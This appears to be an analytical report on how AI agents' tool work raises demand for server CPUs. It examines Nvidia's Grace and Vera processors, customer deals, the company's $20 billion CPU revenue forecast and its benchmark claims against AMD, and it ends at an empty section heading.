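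Coding is the easiest task to compare across studies. Tools took 25% to 65% of the time in Raj's tests, 39% in Choi's, 20% to 35% in Zheng's after start-up, and at most 18% in Yuan's software engineering tasks. Yuan's figures deserve some extra weight because a higher number would have benefited both Intel and AMD. For a coding agent with a mid-sized model, 15% to 40% seems a fair guess, so the 40% in the worked example is at the high end. All of these studies measured models that were already trained, so the share during reinforcement learning could be quite different.

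Raj and colleagues also measured energy on the machine with Grace and the H200. They counted only the energy above what the chips use when idle. The CPU's part of this was

- 61% for document retrieval,
- 11% to 18% for the math agent, and
- 10% to 16% for the coding agent with up to eight tasks at once, rising to 33% with 128.

The CPU power figures come from subtracting the GPU's power from that of the whole module, so they probably include Grace's memory. When idle, the CPU side drew 140 watts and the GPU 142. While an agent waits ten seconds for a website, it may do almost no calculation, but the server still uses power.

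### Working or waiting

A faster CPU core doesn't reduce the time an agent spends waiting for websites to respond. In Choi's web search tasks, waiting for outside services took 49% of the time, while processing the results on the local CPU took 10.5%. Giving the tools eight cores instead of two made these tasks only 1.04 times as fast. The same change made document retrieval 13 times as fast, because several searches were competing for the cores. Coding became 1.88 times as fast when the model responded at its normal speed, but only 1.09 times as fast when the model took three times as long to respond. One set of coding tasks was slow mainly because the disk couldn't keep up.

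Cheap cores may be enough for many coding agents. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent used on average 7.6% of one core with one model and 13.2% with the other. Memory was a bigger problem. An agent needed about 185 megabytes most of the time, but running tests could raise this to 2 to 4 gigabytes for a second or two. If each agent had enough memory for its peak, a machine with 128 gigabytes could hold 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of its 24 cores. By the same arithmetic, a Grace with 480 gigabytes could hold 120 to 240 agents, which would use an average of 9 to 32 of its 72 cores.

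Average use can hide short bursts in which a fast core matters, but Adiletta's experiment suggests that the gain is limited there too. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the median task only about 1.15 times as fast, excluding time spent in the model. That is roughly what would happen if a quarter of the non-model time depended on clock speed and the rest was spent on things such as waiting for memory, storage or the network. With eight agents running at once, the speedup was 1.34 times.

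Nvidia claims that Vera, Grace's successor, is up to 1.5 times as fast per core as x86 chips. If all 24 seconds of CPU time in the worked example shrank by that factor, the task would take 52 seconds instead of 60. If only a quarter of them did, it would take 58. (Clock speed is an imperfect stand-in here, because a better-designed core can also spend less time waiting for memory.)

Adiletta and colleagues also varied the speed of the shared cache and the connections between cores, which correspond to Nvidia's fabric. Quadrupling that speed cut the average time of a single agent's tasks by about 5%. The speed mattered more when several agents ran at once. It might matter still more on a server running dozens of agents, but the test used eight cores on a desktop chip, so it can't show whether that is true.

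Jensen Huang argued against cheap cores on NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May 2026. He said that cloud companies used to care about dollars per core because people rented cores, but "agents don't rent cores. They just want the work to be done fast." The companies that run agents do rent cores, though, and they will care about the price because they pay for idle time too. Chang and colleagues point out that a rented sandbox keeps costing money while it waits for the model's output. In a day of records from a coding agent in commercial use, they found that the median session was active for only 20% of its duration. The idle time included waiting for a person to approve a step or give the next instruction.

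### From eight GPUs per CPU to one

In July, Tom's Hardware reported Buck's remark about Grace servers and added that agents had shifted the ratio of GPUs to CPUs from as high as eight to one toward one to one "in some cases." The article gave no source for these numbers, but they match what Intel had told investors three months earlier.

The Stack quoted Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying that inference (running models rather than training them) once needed one CPU for every eight GPUs, now needed one for every four, and was moving toward parity or beyond. Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, compared kinds of work rather than periods, according to Fortune (2026), giving seven or eight GPUs per CPU for training and three or four for inference. If Zinsner is right, the average number of CPUs per GPU would rise as companies shifted toward inference, even if server designs stayed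 the same.

In April, a one-to-one ratio of CPUs to GPUs was still a forecast. TrendForce's *Intel Says AI Inference Pushes CPU Ratio From 1:8 Toward 1:1* (2026) reported that Tan thought the mix could "eventually" get there, and Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying, driving intensifying shortages* (2026) also said it "could". By July, it was already happening in some cases. Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) cited what customers had told the company and strong demand for its Xeon chips as evidence of the wider shift. Intel should know what its customers are ordering, but it also gains if other buyers believe they need more CPUs. None of these ratios seems to be based on a published count.

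The executives also didn't define "CPU". The term would normally mean a whole chip, which fills one socket, but chips have changed a lot. Nvidia's DGX A100 server of 2020 had two 64-core AMD CPUs and eight GPUs, which was already one CPU for every four GPUs, with 16 cores per GPU. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has one 88-core Vera CPU for every two Rubin GPUs, or 44 cores per GPU. That is twice as many CPU chips per GPU as in the DGX A100, and 2.75 times as many cores. Grace Hopper had one CPU per GPU years earlier, mainly to give the GPU fast access to more memory, so a one-to-one server doesn't necessarily reflect demand from agents.

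The ratio also depends on whether it counts only host CPUs or every CPU server in the data center. Adiletta and colleagues mention a scheduling system for agents that its developers tested on production machines with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs. That is about 1,000 cores, or the equivalent of 11 Vera CPUs, for each GPU, though some of those cores may well have had other work.

The profiling studies give a rough estimate of how many CPU cores coding agents need. In Yuan's command-line tests, two H100s could serve 15 agents before the cache began to fail. At the 13% of a core that Zheng measured per agent, 15 agents would need two cores on average. Even if every agent needed two cores at the same moment, the total would be 30, less than half of one Grace. Newer GPUs have more memory and can serve more agents, but for coding agents like these, each GPU still seems unlikely to need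 its own CPU. Retrieval can need much more CPU time. In Choi's tests, one question per second was enough to fill all 24 virtual cores.

### Moving the tools onto GPUs

On the May call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Huang whether agents' CPU work was new or would replace work for GPUs. Huang answered that an agent's harness and its tools run on CPUs, while "all of the thinking happens on GPUs." He said that billions of agents would one day use tools the way people use PCs, and that "we're going to need a lot more CPUs." He also said that Nvidia was "trying to get all of the world's tools to run on GPUs." Nvidia was working on this with Cadence and Synopsys, which make chip design software, and with Siemens and Adobe.

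These statements can both be true if the number of agent tasks grows faster than the CPU time per task falls. Suppose that 12 of the 24 CPU seconds in the worked example are a simulation, and that a GPU can run it in 2 seconds. The CPU time per task falls by half, so total demand for CPU time still rises if the number of tasks more than doubles. Huang expects the number of agents to grow from a few hundred thousand to a few billion, so both statements could be true even if his forecast is much too optimistic.

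But the move would weaken the case for an especially fast CPU. The task would take 50 seconds, and the CPU's share would drop from 40% to 24%, so doubling the CPU's speed would save 6 seconds instead of 12.

Tools that repeat the same calculation over a lot of data are the easiest to move to a GPU. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) timed 19 agent tools, on both CPUs and GPUs where possible. It used standard collections of images, recorded speech and text, which suggests that many of the tools were small AI models, which suit GPUs. Searching a large set of documents is also a good candidate, and it accounts for the highest CPU shares that Raj and Choi measured. Compilers, command-line programs and the harness are much harder to move, because each step tends to depend on the one before. Many of these jobs are short, and in Zheng's coding tasks they left the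 CPU core idle most of the time. Agents could therefore need many more CPUs in total while giving buyers less reason to pay extra for fast ones.

Huang's list of software to move onto GPUs conflicts more directly with what Buck said in July. The list included "data processing engines and database engines," and data processing was Buck's example of what customers did with standalone Grace servers. If Nvidia succeeds, some of the work customers bought those servers for will move to its GPUs. Nvidia can afford to lose some CPU sales because it also sells GPUs, which are by far its larger business. Intel has more to lose because it depends much more on CPUs.

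## February to May 2026: Nvidia begins selling CPUs as a separate business

Nvidia had offered CPU-only versions of Grace since 2022, but in early 2026 it began to present CPUs as a separate business. On 26 January, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia would sell Vera "as a standalone part of the infrastructure," according to TechSpot. The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market* dated the start of separate CPU sales to that month and named CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, as the first customer. That date fits only Vera, since Isambard 3 had already been running on CPU-only Grace nodes for a year.

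### The Meta agreement

On 17 February, Meta and Nvidia announced a multi-year agreement for "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, along with networking equipment and Grace servers without GPUs. The companies called the Grace servers the first "large-scale Grace-only deployment," according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*. The servers were for Meta's production data centers, which run its live services. Meta was also testing Vera, and large Vera-only deployments could begin as soon as 2027.

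The rollout of the Grace servers seems to have started already, though press reports mostly described it as a plan. Buck told The Register that Meta was seeing up to twice the performance per watt on some workloads, so Meta must have had Grace servers to test. A week later, on NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that Meta "is deploying" Nvidia's CPUs along with its GPUs.

Meta's own announcement was much vaguer. Meta (2026) wrote that the partnership would support AI training and inference "as well as our core business." The announcement didn't mention Grace, and CPUs came up only in a quotation from Huang. Meta also said it had adopted Nvidia's confidential computing for private messaging in WhatsApp. This technology protects data while a processor is working on it.

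Neither company disclosed a price or a number of CPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy "a similar number" of Grace CPUs as GPUs, which would mean millions. Nothing in the companies' statements supports this, and Nvidia had shipped only about 2.5 million Grace CPUs to all customers by the end of May. Ben Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies estimated the value of the whole deal at billions of dollars, and The Register at tens of billions. Those estimates include the GPUs, so they reveal little about Meta's spending on CPUs.

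Buck named back-end work, such as running databases, as the workload for Grace, which matches his description in July of what customers did with standalone Grace servers. None of the statements about Meta's Grace servers mentioned agents. Buck's figure of "up to" twice the performance per watt is hard to interpret because it is unclear from the reports which chip Meta compared Grace with.

Meta may have placed its CPU-only order for reasons other than preferring Nvidia's chip to one from Intel or AMD. XPU.pub's *Adopting Grace, Meta is Nvidia’s First Major Server-Processor Customer* pointed out that Nvidia's GPUs were in short supply, and that customers have long tried to get a bigger share of a scarce chip by buying more from its maker. Intel was short of manufacturing capacity too, so Grace may have filled a gap in Meta's server orders. There is no direct evidence that Meta bought CPUs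 to get more GPUs, but it had a lot at stake in its relationship with Nvidia, accounting for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026).

XPU.pub also suggested that Meta was preparing to move more of its software to Arm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all designed their own Arm server CPUs, and Grace would let Meta start the move before committing to Vera or a custom design.

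A second deal fits that explanation. In April, Meta agreed to use Graviton, Amazon's Arm CPU, and Amazon's *Meta signs agreement with AWS to power agentic AI* described agents as a main reason. Futurum's *Meta’s AWS Pact Reframes the Graviton CPU as an AI Workhorse* put the deal at tens of millions of cores. Matching ten million cores would take about 139,000 Grace CPUs, and matching thirty million would take about 417,000. Meta was therefore moving to Arm on a large scale, but the deal it publicly tied to agents was with Amazon.

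### The launch of Vera

On the February earnings call, Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers asked Huang why Nvidia was selling Vera on its own. Huang said Nvidia had designed its CPUs to process a lot of data, with fast memory and high single-thread performance. He also mentioned the CPU work involved in training models to use tools.

Huang then cited Amdahl's law, which here means that as GPUs get faster, the CPU's work takes up a larger share of the total time. He said this was why Nvidia had built Grace to be "extraordinarily great" at single-thread performance, though that description fits Vera, which has custom cores, better than Grace, which uses standard Arm cores.

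Nvidia launched Vera as a product on 16 March at GTC, its annual conference. In the keynote, Huang said "We are selling a lot of CPU standalone" and predicted a multibillion-dollar business, according to Grande AI Hub Digest (2026). He also said that Nvidia had never thought it would sell CPUs that way, although it had announced CPU-only Grace systems four years earlier. He may have meant that Nvidia had not expected to sell so many.

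In its launch announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said it was working with Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale to deploy Vera. It also named Cloudflare, Crusoe, Together AI and Vultr among the cloud companies "planning to deploy" the chip. Four research centers also planned to deploy it. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs Vista, had tested Vera on six scientific programs and planned to offer Vera nodes to the CPU users of its next supercomputer, Horizon, later that year.

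Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was adopting Vera for its coding agents. Redpanda, whose software moves streams of data between programs, reported up to 5.5 times lower latency on Vera than on other systems it had tested. Nvidia wrote that Redpanda "is using" Vera, but Redpanda's chief executive, Alex Gallego, said only that the company had "recently tested" it.

Nvidia also named 19 companies that would build or sell Vera systems, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. Those four matter most for ordinary corporate customers, who tend to buy from a familiar server maker. But a server maker can list a machine without knowing how many it will sell, so the list is better evidence of availability than of demand. In May, Nvidia called Vera servers from the four "the first standard CPU option beyond x86." HPE had already built the Isambard 3 supercomputer with Grace, but as a special order.

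Nvidia said in March that Vera was in "full production," but its partners would not have systems available until the second half of the year. By the end of May, the date given for those systems was "this fall."

At the same conference, Buck claimed less for Vera than Nvidia's launch announcement, which called it "the new CPU standard" for the most important AI workloads. According to the Tom's Hardware transcript, he said that one SKU of CPU would not serve the world, and also said, "We only are going to build one Vera SKU." Intel and AMD sell many versions of their server chips, so customers can choose by core count or price. In July, Tom's Hardware wrote that most data center work still consisted of "legacy" tasks and that it expected this to remain true for several years.

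### Orders, plans and trials

In May, Buck personally delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle for them to try. NVIDIA (2026) described the visits in a promotional post. At SpaceXAI, Elon Musk asked about the cores, the memory layout and the cooling. The company was evaluating Vera for reinforcement learning and for the simulations it uses in training.

Karan Batta, who leads product management for Oracle's cloud, said that Oracle planned to deploy "hundreds of thousands" of Vera CPUs beginning in 2026. This was the largest number any customer had given for Vera by the end of May. Batta didn't say how many would be in standalone servers rather than in Vera Rubin systems, which also contain Vera CPUs. Oracle later decided to pair some of its Rubin GPUs with Intel hosts, which suggests that its Vera plan was not just a by-product of its GPU orders.

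On 31 May, at an event in Taipei, NVIDIA (2026) published a new list of customers that described the AI companies inconsistently. In the summary at the top, NVIDIA wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were "planning to adopt" Vera. Further down, it listed them among the customers "exploring" Vera and wrote that Anthropic "is evaluating adding Vera" for agent work that needs a lot of CPU time. James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, called Vera "a promising part of the ecosystem," which doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. Anthropic therefore belongs with the companies that were trying Vera rather than those that had ordered it.

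Nvidia described the cloud companies ByteDance, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Oracle as "exploring" Vera in one paragraph and "planning to deploy" it in another.

The table sorts the main customers by the firmest statement that they or Nvidia had made by the end of May:

| Customer | Firmest statement | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Deploying standalone Grace; large-scale Vera possible from 2027 | Not disclosed |
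| Oracle | Will deploy Vera from 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of CPUs, split unknown |
| Texas Advanced Computing Center | Vera nodes in Horizon in 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Cursor | Adopting Vera for coding agents | Not disclosed |
| New York Stock Exchange | Will use Vera to expand message processing | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave, ByteDance, Cloudflare, Lambda and other cloud companies | Planning to deploy Vera | Not disclosed |
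| Anthropic, SpaceXAI | Evaluating Vera | First systems delivered |
| OpenAI | Exploring Vera; also listed as planning to adopt it | First systems delivered |

None of these statements discloses a purchase order for standalone Vera servers. Companies often keep such details private, so some customers had probably placed orders by then. But the AI companies that run the most agents had made weaker public commitments than Oracle, which would rent the CPUs to others. The stock exchange's use was unrelated to agents. The exchange processes more than 1.1 trillion messages a day and wanted more capacity with less delay.

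Meta and Alibaba were on the March list but not the 31 May one. That doesn't show that either had dropped its plans. Meta's large deployment wasn't due until 2027. Alibaba's absence is harder to explain. Chip exports to China are not an obvious reason, because ByteDance stayed on the list.

Eleven days earlier, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had told investors that "every major" hyperscaler was working with Nvidia to deploy Vera. The list did not include Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the three largest cloud companies. Nvidia described CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius as hyperscalers in its announcement, but it counted AI cloud companies like these in a separate category in the financial results it published that month. The announcements therefore make hyperscaler support look broader than the named customers justify, although Amazon received its first Vera server in August.

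### The $20 billion forecast

Kress made that statement on the earnings call of 20 May. She also told investors that Nvidia had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year," which would set it up to become the world's leading CPU supplier. Vivek Arya, the Bank of America analyst, asked whether the $20 billion was for standalone Vera CPUs or included those sold as part of Vera Rubin. Huang replied: "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU." He then listed four uses of Vera:

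- **GPU systems.** Vera is the host CPU in Vera Rubin.
- **Standalone CPU servers.** These do general computing, including the tool work of agents.
- **Storage.** Vera comes with Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network adapter and software for managing stored data.
- **Security.** Vera comes with the same adapter and software that isolates customers' work and supports confidential computing.

At the end of the list, Huang repeated that the $20 billion was standalone.

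The two statements describe different amounts of business. "Total CPU revenue" would normally include the Grace CPUs in Grace Blackwell systems and the Veras in Vera Rubin. Huang said Nvidia expected to sell millions of Rubin GPUs and charged for the Veras attached to them. A large part of the $20 billion could then come from customers who were buying GPUs and got the CPUs with them. On Huang's reading, all of it would come from customers who chose to buy a CPU from Nvidia, which would be far better evidence for the company's case. It is unclear whether he counted the storage and security products as standalone, because they don't need a GPU but he listed them separately.

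Press reports also differed on which products the figure covered. Channel Dive reported that Vera would bring in the $20 billion, while The Stack applied the figure to Nvidia's CPUs in general.

Huang's version is probably what Nvidia meant. He was answering a direct question, and Kress was on the call and didn't correct him. Just before giving the figure, she had described a $200 billion market that Nvidia had "never addressed before," which can't mean host CPUs, because Nvidia had sold those for years. The description isn't quite true of standalone CPUs either, if Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of Grace servers. Later in the call, Huang said Nvidia's forecast of $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through 2027 excluded standalone Vera. He expected Vera to be the second-largest addition to that total, after Nvidia's growing share of the most advanced AI models.

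But $20 billion is a lot for a product that was only just reaching customers. "This year" most likely means Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year, which ends in late January 2027. The first quarter ended on 26 April 2026. If nearly all the money came in the remaining three quarters, standalone CPUs would have to bring in almost $7 billion a quarter, about 11% of Nvidia's $60 billion in data center computing revenue in the first quarter. Nvidia can record sales of chips to server makers before finished servers reach their users, so $20 billion is possible even with an autumn launch.

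Nvidia didn't give a price for Vera on the call, so any unit count is a guess. At $10,000 per standalone CPU, including memory, $20 billion would mean 2 million CPUs, and at $20,000 it would mean 1 million. Either number would be large compared with the 2.5 million Graces Nvidia had shipped in total. Oracle's plan could cover a good part of the 1 million, but the other public commitments didn't include quantities.

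"Visibility" is also less certain than revenue. Companies usually use the word for orders received and purchases that customers have told them to expect. Nvidia records revenue only when it delivers, and deliveries can slip into the next year if a part is late or a customer's building isn't ready. Huang expected supply to be short for "the entire life of Vera Rubin," so Nvidia could have had demand for $20 billion of CPUs without being able to make them all in time.

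This can't be checked against Nvidia's accounts, which didn't report CPU revenue separately. On the same call, the company introduced new sales categories, dividing data center revenue between hyperscale customers and everyone else. It also reported separate figures for computing and networking. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked how the "surprising CPU number" was spread across the new categories. Huang explained the categories at length but didn't give a split.

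### Paying for cores or for tokens

On the same call, Huang proposed judging a CPU by how many tokens the whole data center produces per dollar, instead of by dollars per core. Companies that run AI models sell their output in tokens, so he argued that they should care about this measure even if each core costs more.

Suppose a data center spends $90 an hour on GPUs and $10 on CPUs, and produces 100 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then cost $1. Replacing the CPUs with faster ones that have the same number of cores but cost 50% more raises the total to $105 an hour. If the GPUs had been waiting for the CPUs and output rises by 8%, a million tokens now cost about 97 cents, even though the old measure, cost per core, is 50% higher. Any increase in output above 5% would make the faster CPUs worthwhile.

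If other requests already keep the GPUs busy, faster CPUs don't increase token output, and the cost rises to $1.05. Users may still get answers sooner, and some would pay for that. The argument is strongest where GPUs often wait and CPUs are a small part of the total cost. It is much weaker for separate CPU servers that run agents' tools and could use cheaper chips without slowing the GPUs.

Cores also remained a common unit of sale. Futurum measured Meta's Graviton deal in cores, although agents were a main reason for the deal. Nvidia itself advertised that a rack of 256 Vera CPUs could run more than 22,500 separate environments at full performance. That is about one environment per core, since each CPU has 88 cores and the rack has 22,528.

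## Vera, the successor to Grace: design and measured speed

Nvidia's argument for paying more per core depends on having better cores to sell. Vera replaces Grace's standard Arm cores with Nvidia's own Olympus cores and has more than twice the memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* lists the main changes:

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Threads (instruction sequences it can run at once) | 72 | 176 |
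| Private level-2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared cache | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 512 GB/s | Up to 1,200 GB/s |
| Memory capacity | Up to 480 GB | Up to 1.5 TB |
| NVLink-C2C | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Rated power | 250 W | 250 to 450 W |

### Inside the Olympus core

A CPU core runs through a few billion cycles per second, and in each one it decodes some instructions and starts carrying them out. In a technical post on Vera's Olympus core, NVIDIA says it designed the core to do more per cycle rather than to run at a higher clock speed. The company says Olympus gets 1.5 times as much done per cycle as Grace's cores.

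Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle, turning their binary codes into operations for the rest of the core. AMD's Zen 5 core decodes eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. But x86 cores such as Zen 5 also have a store of instructions they have already decoded, so they can skip the decoder when a program repeats itself. Olympus has no such store. In a July 2026 white paper, reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, Nvidia argued that the store helps less when a program's code is too big to fit in it. Compilers and the software that runs Python are examples of such programs.

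They also jump often from one part of their code to another. The Python interpreter reads one step of the user's program, say an addition, and jumps to its own code for additions. Then it reads the next step and jumps somewhere else. To keep the decoder supplied, the core has to predict where each jump will go, and if the prediction is wrong, it must discard the work it has done since. Olympus has a "neural" predictor, which learns patterns from earlier jumps, and it can follow two jumps in one cycle.

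Reordering deals with a different delay, the wait for data from memory. Suppose a program loads a price from memory, adds tax to it, and then adds one to a counter. If the price is in main memory, loading it can take hundreds of cycles. The core can't add the tax until the price arrives, so it updates the counter first. All modern server cores do this, and a core that can look further ahead in the program can find more work to do while it waits. Nvidia describes Olympus's window, which limits how far ahead it can look, as large but hasn't disclosed its size. Olympus can also predict the price, if earlier loads showed a stable pattern, and calculate the tax immediately. It checks the prediction when the real price arrives.

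The graph prefetcher fetches data before the program needs it. Ordinary prefetchers do this well when a program reads through memory in order, but badly when it reads a list of memory locations and visits each one, because the locations are scattered. Programs follow such lists when they process graphs, such as web pages connected by links, and in Python, where a list holds the memory locations of its items. The graph prefetcher detects the connection between the list and the items, reads ahead in the list, and fetches the items early. ServeTheHome's reviewer knew of nothing similar from AMD or Intel.

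Each Olympus core can run two threads. Intel and AMD cores have done this for years with simultaneous multithreading, in which the threads compete for many of the same resources. Nvidia's version, Spatial Multithreading, divides more of the core between them. One thread might run an agent's Python code while the other handles logging and network traffic, without slowing the first much. Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether a busy thread can borrow resources that the other isn't using. *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026) criticizes Nvidia's paper for depicting x86 threads as taking turns, when an x86 core can work on both at once. It still calls Olympus "genuinely formidable," based on early independent tests.

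### Why Vera has 88 cores

Vera, like Grace, has all its cores on a single piece of silicon. AMD and Intel build their CPUs from chiplets, which allows many more cores in one package. AMD's EPYC 9755 has 128, and other models have 192 or 256. The drawback is a delay when a core needs data that a core on another chiplet has just changed, because the request and the reply may both have to cross a connecting chip.

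In Nvidia's tests against AMD's EPYC 9755, messages between cores took up to 50% less time on Vera, and the longest waits for memory under heavy load were up to 40% shorter. The AMD chip was slightly faster between cores in the same cluster.

Chipmaking machines can print only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon, or die. Buck told Tom's Hardware in July that Vera doesn't have 128 cores partly because "we've dedicated so much of the die area toward the fabric." He said the fabric's 3.4 TB/s let every core reach every cache and memory controller at full speed. Nvidia gave 3.2 TB/s for Grace, so the total has hardly grown, although Vera has 22% more cores. If the two figures measure the same thing, bandwidth per core has fallen from 44 to 39 GB/s, which is still almost three times what the memory can supply per core.

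Buck also asked whether Intel and others could build a similar fabric, and said the trade-off for them would "come at the cost of the legacy workload." One such workload is renting out small slices of a server. The slices rarely need to exchange data, so a cloud company gains little from Vera's fabric and has fewer cores to rent.

Agents' sandboxes closely resemble those small slices, which is a problem for Nvidia. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* points out that a sandbox generally uses one to four cores. If the operating system places it sensibly, it fits within one cluster of AMD cores and avoids the slow trips between chiplets. (Patrick Kennedy, who wrote the article, disclosed that the site works with both AMD and Nvidia.) A job that needs more than 88 cores also has to use a second Vera, while on the EPYC 9755 it can stay in one package.

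Vera's design should help more when one big job spreads over many cores that share data. Nvidia tested this with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Vera ran it 29.3 times as fast with 32 cores as with one, while the AMD chip ran it a little over 10 times as fast. This test is more like data processing than a coding agent's work.

Nvidia also argues that Vera is easier to program because each chip's memory appears to software as one region, while a two-CPU x86 server can have as many as 32. Cozma and Lam object that the owner of an x86 server can set the number of regions.

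### Memory, and 256 chips in a rack

Vera's memory comes in eight modules, each 16 bytes wide and making up to 9.6 billion transfers per second:

$$8 \times 16 \times 9.6 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.23 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes per second}$$

Nvidia rounds this to 1.2 TB/s, which works out to 13.6 GB/s for each of the 88 cores. Nvidia's own figure of 14 GB/s per core comes from dividing the unrounded bandwidth. The company measured 12.7 GB/s per core, and TechSpot gives 7.6 GB/s per core as the maximum for Grace. A single Vera core can use up to 80 GB/s when the others are less busy.

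Nvidia measured only 3.1 GB/s per core on the EPYC 9755. ServeTheHome thought the comparison was lopsided, because 128 cores share the EPYC's 2024 memory while 88 share Vera's 2026 memory. But Vera's total peak bandwidth is still about twice the EPYC's 0.6 TB/s.

The memory also uses little power. According to Nvidia's white paper, a full set of modules uses 30 to 40 watts, while the ordinary memory in many large servers uses more than 100. Unlike Grace's memory, the modules are removable, so an owner can replace them or increase the server's memory. A two-CPU server can hold 3 TB, enough for the 2 TB database that wouldn't fit on a Grace server.

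Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras has 22,528 cores, about one for each environment that Nvidia advertises. That is generous for coding agents like those in Zheng's study, which averaged 13% of a core or less. Memory wouldn't be a problem either, since 1.5 TB per chip gives each core about 17 GB, and Zheng's agents peaked at 2 to 4 GB. A rack could therefore run several agents per core if users accepted some waiting when many were busy at once.

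The rack figure also doesn't set Vera apart. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* lists more than 27,000 cores for a liquid-cooled rack of its existing 192-core chips, and more than 36,000 for a rack of its upcoming 256-core chips. AMD conceded that sandboxes and cores "aren't directly equivalent." Nvidia's 256 chips and their memory would need about 125 kilowatts at full rated power, excluding network equipment and cooling.

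### Nvidia's speed claims

At launch, Nvidia promised 50% more performance than traditional x86 CPUs, twice the performance per watt and four times the density per rack, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. In July, the white paper added results against a named rival. All the tests in this table are Nvidia's own:

| Claim | Rival | Test |
|---|---|---|
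| 50% faster | "Traditional" x86 | Probably speed per thread on a fully loaded chip |
| 1.5 times as fast per core | AMD EPYC 9755 in July | Matches the SPEC CPU 2026 integer results, divided by cores |
| Twice the performance per watt | "Traditional" x86 | None in the white paper |
| Up to 1.8 times as fast on agent work | AMD EPYC 9755 | Four SPEC programs, divided by cores |
| 1.8 times as fast in reinforcement learning | Not named | Not described |
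| 2.6 times as fast at graph traversal | AMD "Turin" | PageRank |
| 1.2 times as fast at data analytics | "Competition" | ClickHouse database |

The first two are probably the same claim, since Tom's Hardware also read the 50% as speed per thread with the whole chip busy. SPEC CPU 2026 is a newer version of the SPEC test that Nvidia used to promote Grace. In the part that Nvidia ran, every thread works on its own copy of each program, and the score covers the whole server. Two Veras scored 925 and two EPYC 9755s scored 898, a lead of 3%. Dividing by the number of cores gives a very different picture:

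$$\frac{925 / 176}{898 / 256} = \frac{5.26}{3.51} \approx 1.5$$

The same conversion applies to the 1.8 times figure, which comes from programs that compile code, check it for errors or run Python. A Vera server with 176 cores that is 1.8 times as fast per core as a server with 256 does about 1.24 times as much work in total.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that speed per core is the right measure because many sandboxes run at once, while the steps of each agent have to happen in order. This is reasonable for someone waiting for an agent to finish. But a chip with fewer cores tends to do well on this measure because it can give each core more power and memory bandwidth. The AMD chip in Nvidia's comparison has 128 cores and a maximum clock speed of 4.1 gigahertz. AMD also sells the EPYC 9575F, with 64 cores at up to 5 gigahertz, for customers who want fast cores. Using officially published scores,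 ServeTheHome calculated 4.8 to 5.0 points per core for the 9575F and 5.3 for Vera, a lead of 6% to 10% for Vera.

The compiler matters too, as it did in Nvidia's 2022 figures for Grace. Nvidia used GCC for both servers, but AMD's own compiler produces faster programs for its chips. ServeTheHome reported that EPYC 9755 servers have official scores of over 1,000 with it. Using those scores, AMD has the higher total score and Vera's lead per core falls to less than 1.35 times. GCC is probably closer to what an agent would use to compile code, but AMD's compiler may be worth the trouble for software that a company compiles once and runs for years.

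Results for individual programs vary much more than the averages. SPEC (2026) published a run by the server maker Supermicro on two 96-core EPYC 9655 chips, which are closer to Vera in core count. On the chess program Stockfish, the AMD server scored 1,890 and Nvidia's Vera server scored 1,370, making AMD 26% faster per core. On the SQLite database, Vera scored 744 and AMD scored 582, making Vera 39% faster per core. The database result fits Nvidia's emphasis on data-heavy work.

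Nothing in the white paper supports the claim of twice the performance per watt. Rated power allows a rough comparison. Vera and its memory use about 490 watts at most, and an EPYC 9755 and its memory use about 600, assuming the memory accounts for 100. Based on these figures and Nvidia's own SPEC scores, Vera does about 1.26 times as much work per watt as the EPYC. Rated power is a limit rather than a measurement, and Vera may be more efficient at lower power settings, as chips usually are. Still, doubling the performance per watt would require a comparison with a different processor or a test that suits Vera much better.

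The reinforcement learning claim has the weakest support. It rests on what Cozma and Lam call an "unlabeled pictogram," and Nvidia names neither the rival chip nor the model it was training. A proper test would be useful because training agents is one of the main uses Nvidia proposes for Vera.

### Phoronix's tests

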